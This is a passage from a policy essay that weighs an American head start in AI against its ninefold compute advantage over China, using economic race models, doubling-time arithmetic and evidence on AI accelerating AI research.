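A longer lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. China might see a two-year American lead as its last chance to respond, even if the United States saw it as a safety margin. The more convincingly American officials say that the first country to develop such AI will dominate the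 rest, the stronger China's incentive to act becomes.

The Chinese government doesn't seem to be racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. According to Transformer, its main plan for AI never mentions either and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The government also hasn't pooled the country's compute, which a serious state effort would need. Several Chinese companies do say they want to build general intelligence, and the government could change course, so American planners can't rely on this. But if Beijing mainly wants useful AI soon, it has less reason to treat an American slowdown as a chance to gain a decisive advantage.

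### When a head start makes rivals give up

Some economic models of races for a prize show how a head start can discourage a follower from competing at all. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues model two firms that would both lose money if they raced to the end. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its research experience. The firm that started first always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is profitable. The follower can foresee this and drops out at once, even if it is only a day behind.

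This result no longer holds if the follower can jump ahead, for example by completing an important early stage first or by making progress in secret before the leader can respond. Fudenberg and colleagues find that firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and a firm that falls far behind gives up. Frontier AI looks much more like this version. American companies regularly overtake one another, and a new method such as o1's can open a new stage. Leaks make it even harder for a small lead to deter rivals, because the follower can gain experience without paying for all the research behind it.

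*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the idea to two countries racing towards transformative AI. It adds that a country benefits from ordinary discoveries along the way. In each period, both countries decide whether to pay for research. A discovery may win the race, but research can also cause accidents that harm both sides.

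A large gap persuades the follower to quit if ordinary discoveries are worth little. If they are worth enough, the follower continues even with no hope of winning. The draft's own example shows why. A period of research costs 1, plus an expected 0.25 from accidents. It has a 40% chance of producing a discovery that the leader already has, which is worth 0.45 to the follower in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected benefit is

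0.4 × 0.45 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 3.4

The follower gets nearly three times what it spends, before counting any chance of winning. If each discovery were worth 0.1 per period, the benefit would fall to 0.76 and a distant follower would stop. AI today is closer to the first case. Chinese companies can sell models that are six months behind, and their government wants AI for factories and offices, so an American lead of a year or two probably wouldn't persuade them to stop.

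The two countries might still avoid a race if the leader shares some of its older discoveries in return for the follower staying out. In the draft's example, this works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower prefers to race because it might win, and with a gap of three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It complicates Anthropic's view that talks with China go best when America has a large lead, because a large lead makes China more willing to accept terms but can leave the United States with too little reason to offer any.

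Leaks would weaken such a deal. In the model, knowledge reaches the follower only if the leader shares it or the follower discovers it. If Chinese developers can already get much of the leader's knowledge through distillation and published research, the United States has less to offer in return for restraint. Leaks also stop the gap from growing large enough to discourage the follower. But a follower that gets discoveries free has less reason to pay for its own research, so it might race less hard while the leader is still making discoveries it can copy.

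### Why a leader may gain less from the next discovery

Economists have also disagreed about whether leaders or challengers try harder to innovate. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) argued that a monopolist has more to lose than a challenger has to gain, so it will patent inventions first to keep others out. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that the challenger can try harder if nobody knows when the invention will come.

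Suppose an old product earns its maker $10 million a year, and a new one would earn $15 million and make the old one worthless. If a challenger is certain to invent the new product next month, the incumbent stands to lose all its income and has a very strong incentive to invent it first. But if the date is uncertain, the incumbent keeps earning $10 million a year until someone succeeds. Inventing the new product sooner would add only $5 million a year for the incumbent, while a challenger would gain the full $15 million. The challenger therefore invests more and is more likely to invent it first. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites several studies of real industries in which firms that were behind had stronger incentives to innovate than firms defending a lead.

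This supports part of Karpf's suspicion. A company that already has the best-selling model loses less from a joint slowdown than a challenger does, because the challenger's best chance of displacing it is a breakthrough, which the slowdown would delay.

Leaks weaken a leading company's reason to wait. In Reinganum's model, the incumbent can wait because its old product keeps earning until someone invents a better one. But if rivals can match an AI model within three or four months by copying it, that income soon shrinks even if no one makes a new discovery. The leading company then has little income to protect, and needs a new model almost as badly as its challengers do.

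## What changes if physical limits matter less

Whether economic might matters more than moving first depends partly on how tightly physical limits constrain AI. If chips, power stations and factories take years to build, a large stock of them is worth more than a lead of a few months. Those limits could loosen in three ways, which help different sides.

| What becomes easy | Value of a head start | Position of a follower with few chips |
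|---|---|---|
| Cheap research: AI improves with little extra compute | Rises, because better AI quickly builds better AI | Can copy cheaply |
| Fast conversion: AI quickly becomes factories, robots and weapons | Rises, because the leader's industry starts growing first | Still needs an industrial base to begin with |
| Plentiful chips and energy for everyone | Changes little | Can copy cheaply and run what it copies |

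Some advances take little compute. The main reinforcement learning run for DeepSeek's R1, for example, needed only about 500 chips. If most advances were like that, extra chips would speed up research very little. If the exponent in the square-root rule were 0.1 instead of 0.5, for instance, a lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute would do research only 13% faster. AI researchers could then keep improving AI on the chips a company already owned, a process called a software intelligence explosion. But a follower that stole the method could start the same process on its own small stock of chips.

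Plentiful chips would also eliminate the American advantage in compute, but they wouldn't make anyone's research self-accelerating. Masoud (2026) argues in *Diffuse and Democratize* that where progress is fast and copying is easy, compute is a temporary advantage at best, and countries compete on how well they use AI. If bottlenecks persist, control of chips and data centres matters much more.

### Conversion time and lag

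Conversion time is how long a leader needs to turn a capability lead into a lasting economic, industrial or military advantage. A head start produces that advantage only if the conversion time is shorter than the follower's lag. If China lags by six months, the United States can finish a four-month project before any Chinese developer has an equally good model. A two-year project will still need another 18 months when China gets such a model and can start the same project.

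Some software work passes this test, such as the month of security fixes that Firefox's makers carried out with Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the economy is far slower. Masoud, drawing on Ding's work, notes that electricity transformed American productivity decades after the dynamo's invention, once factories had reorganised and retrained their workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

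Slower research need not lengthen the conversion time and could even shorten it, because a leader can move chips from research to factories, offices and laboratories. But the follower can use public models too, so the leader gets exclusive use only of models it keeps for itself and its allies. If someone steals such a model, the lag falls to almost nothing, and few conversions are fast enough to finish within it.

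### A head start and a ninefold advantage on one scale

A simple illustration lets us compare the two arguments directly. Suppose that at some level of AI capability a country's output starts to double at regular intervals, and that every country grows at the same rate once it has started. A country with *R* times the resources of its rival is then as well placed as one with equal resources that started earlier by

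log₂(*R*) × doubling time

America's nine-to-one advantage in AI compute is log₂(9), or about 3.2 doublings. The table converts these doublings into time. It also shows how much larger one of two otherwise equal countries would be if it had a six-month head start.

| Doubling time | Head start equal to a ninefold advantage | Value of a six-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.3 years | 1.2 times the output |
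| 1 year | 3.2 years | 1.4 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 years | 1.6 times |
| 2 months | 6.3 months | 8 times |

If output doubles every two years, the United States' ninefold advantage would let it start growing six years after China and still be level, so giving up a six-month lead would matter very little. If output doubles every two months, the United States could start only slightly more than six months after China and still be level. The six-month lead becomes worth more than the ninefold advantage only when the doubling time falls below about 1.9 months.

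The United States currently has both advantages, so the comparison shows how much of the lead it could give up. The result assumes that both countries grow equally fast, that neither copies the other after starting, and that the resource in which the United States leads nine to one drives growth. The last assumption is doubtful for robots and factories, because China leads in industrial robots and electric power. If China began with twice the relevant industrial base, the United States would need a head start of one doubling time to draw level.

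Leaks shorten the head start but don't change how many chips each country has. If China obtains the critical capability two months after the United States instead of six, and each doubling takes two months, the American advantage from starting first falls from eightfold to twofold. Economic might is therefore a safer advantage than a head start when secrets are hard to keep, unless the secret makes chips matter less.

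### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

If output doubles at a steady rate, starting first brings a one-time gain in share. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output and doubles it every year while the rest of the world stands still would have a share of about 32% after six months. If everyone else then started growing at the same rate, its share would stay there. It would have to grow alone for nearly five years to reach 90%, far longer than the current lag.

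Suppose growth accelerates, so that a leader's first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower starts from the same size six months later and grows in the same way. The leader is three times as large as the follower 21 months after the leader starts, and nine times as large after a little over 23 months. A country with a short lead could therefore outgrow the rest without attacking anyone, provided the acceleration lasts long enough.

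Growth would eventually run into limits on materials, energy and land. A follower could then catch up, unless the leader had already taken the scarce resources or used its temporary advantage to stop the follower.

Leads developed more slowly in the simulations in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Even with self-improving AI, leaders typically took about ten years to gain a decisive lead, although some took only three. The simulated follower responded only once the income gap was apparent. A rival that recognised the danger early would have a better chance, and a strong reason to interfere while the gap was still small.

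### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Of the ways physical limits could come to matter less, the one with the most evidence is that AI makes research easier, because AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. The closest outside look at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

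The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. Fear of spillovers has thus made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the acceleration can continue.

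If the doubling is real, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and larger training runs. If only the methods improve faster, they must do so perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to two to three times to allow for uncertainty.
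2. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the necessary speed-up to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with the tenfold figure, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

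A small experiment avoided that problem by measuring results. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The task was unusually suitable for AI because anyone can immediately check whether a script runs faster.

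None of this acceleration took place on a fixed stock of chips. You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

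software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so the company's accounts could settle whether it bought the extra compute.

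### Whether the acceleration could continue without more chips

A software intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) express this condition as a return on software research. If doubling total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, the return is above one and progress can accelerate on fixed hardware. If the return is below one, progress slows.

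Cunningham and colleagues express a similar condition in terms developers could measure. They estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, and that finding the next doubling takes about twice the research effort. Progress would therefore sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also doubled research productivity, a gain of roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, by which time its engineers reported a fourfold rise in productivity. That is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well short of 15%.

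How strongly that counts against an explosion depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite an estimate of tenfold. At tenfold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the same 9% would exceed it. But the fourfold productivity gain is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

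Tadepalli (2026) finds the same uncertainty by a different argument. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion requires AI both to learn more kinds of research task and to do them with less computing. People remain the bottleneck if efficient AI can't do some essential task, and a fixed stock of chips can't run enough copies of a model that does everything but needs too much computing. The estimated return is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed one for an explosion. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

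Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high. These shortages could matter a lot because some of the biggest breakthroughs, including the transformer, bring benefits only at large scale, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) explains. Thousands of AI researchers sharing a small amount of compute for experiments might miss the next such breakthrough, or find it and lack the chips to benefit from it.

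Data could be another bottleneck, since much of what looks like better algorithms is better training data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the interviewer accepts this and describes a study that compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training than model designs did. But most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which an AI researcher could automate. Tom Davidson of Forethought also doubts that data would stop an intelligence explosion. The objection is stronger for skills that are hard to score, because developers first have to work out what good performance looks like.

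An acceleration could therefore be narrow. AI might improve quickly at coding, mathematics and algorithm design but slowly at running a business or a factory. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. A narrow acceleration would widen the American lead on some benchmarks, but the conversion time for most of the economy would stay long.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to remain the bottleneck even if AI does every task anyone can specify, because people will still do the work between those tasks. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster. METR's findings count against the strongest version of this view, since Anthropic's models seem to be improving faster. The findings don't show that people could leave the process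 altogether.

Informed people still disagree about the odds of a feedback loop that, on fixed compute, might compress ten years of progress into six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20% chance of such a loop within three years, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation of work is 2040. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in September, before METR's assessment, that the companies' published data was not strong evidence of an imminent explosion.

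There is now good evidence for acceleration when compute is growing, but much weaker evidence that it would continue on a fixed stock of chips. The chance that it would is still large enough that a leader deciding how far to slow down should plan for it.

### How fast robots and factories could grow

Fast conversion has less support. AI chip production is the closest thing today to rapid industrial growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, and in October Epoch estimated that new capacity was doubling every nine months. At a nine-month doubling time, America's ninefold advantage in computing capacity amounts to a lead of more than two years, compared with only six months in models.

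Even those rates overstate how fast industry overall can grow. Chipmakers can switch existing factories to AI chips and design chips that do more work, but neither method would double the world's output of steel or electricity. Capacity from new advanced factories grows more slowly. SMIC's planned expansion to 2027 implies a doubling time of roughly two years.

For industrial growth to speed up greatly, robots would have to do much of the building, and they are still learning simple jobs. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. That would be progress, but those robots would still be far from able to build a chip factory or another robot.

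Politics can also slow construction. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A government that felt threatened might override such opposition, and much better AI could design machines that are easier to build. Still, nothing in current industry comes close to doubling the number of factories and robots every two months, though that pace is a possibility to plan for. Software weapons are the main exception to these limits, because an attacker can copy a hacking agent as soon as it works.

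### What a slowdown does in each case

If physical limits constrain research less, there is a greater risk that a follower reaches self-reinforcing progress during the slowdown. To illustrate this with the catch-up model, suppose a software intelligence explosion begins 14 points above the leader's present level. At 14 points a year, the leader gets there in a year and the follower six months later. The table shows what happens if all the leading American developers halve their speed and so take two years. It assumes that once each side reaches that level, the number of AI workers it can run doubles every two months through better software.

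| Follower's own progress per year | Leader's head start after slowing | Advantage when the second side starts |
|---|---|---|
| None, it only copies | 6 months | Leader, 8 times |
| 3.5 points | 4.2 months | Leader, 4.3 times |
| 7 points | 1.4 months | Leader, 1.6 times |
| 14 points, it copies nothing | Follower starts 6 months earlier | Follower, 8 times |

Slowing down gives the leader a year for safety work. The leader gives up nothing if the follower only copies, but it loses most of its advantage if the follower can progress on its own at half the leader's original speed. These ratios don't include America's extra chips, which would help to the extent that AI workers still need them.

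Timing matters most in the last row. If the American developers returned to full speed after 18 months, they would do so just as the follower's explosion began, and would need another three months to reach the level where their own could begin. By then the follower would have grown 2.8-fold. For both explosions to begin at the same time, the American developers would have to return to full speed after 12 months, when the follower caught up with them. They might not know when this happened, especially if the follower kept its best model secret.

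A fixed end date is therefore a poor way to limit a slowdown. It would be safer to decide in advance how close a follower may come to automating its research before the leader speeds up again, and to leave a margin for hidden progress. A follower could exploit this rule by pretending to be further behind than it is, so the leader would need good intelligence or inspections.

Limits on compute also do less to slow progress if research depends less on compute. In Tadepalli's formula, a company that cut its research compute to a quarter would make progress 46% more slowly. If AI then made its research labour about three times as productive, it would return to its original speed. If the exponent on compute were only 0.1, the same cut would slow progress by 13%. Limits on compute would therefore be least effective where explosive progress was most likely, and governments would have to restrict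 how companies use AI in research, as the proposed waiting periods do.

If conversion is fast but research still needs many chips, how much a leader loses by slowing its research depends on whether today's models are good enough to start rapid industrial growth. If they are, the leader can slow down, use the spare chips in industry and lose little. If the necessary capability is a year or two away, slowing down delays the start of the leader's industrial growth while China, with its larger industrial base, waits for the same capability. An American lead in models could then be worth more than the current one, because it would have to make up for having fewer factories than China.

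If chips and energy were plentiful, the United States would lose the reserve that lets it recover from a slowdown. Followers could run as many experiments as the leader, so their own progress would be faster and copying would matter less to them. The United States would have only a small lead even at full speed, and would lose it soon after slowing down alone. A joint slowdown would also be harder to arrange, because many more developers could do frontier research and inspectors could no longer find them by tracking scarce chips.
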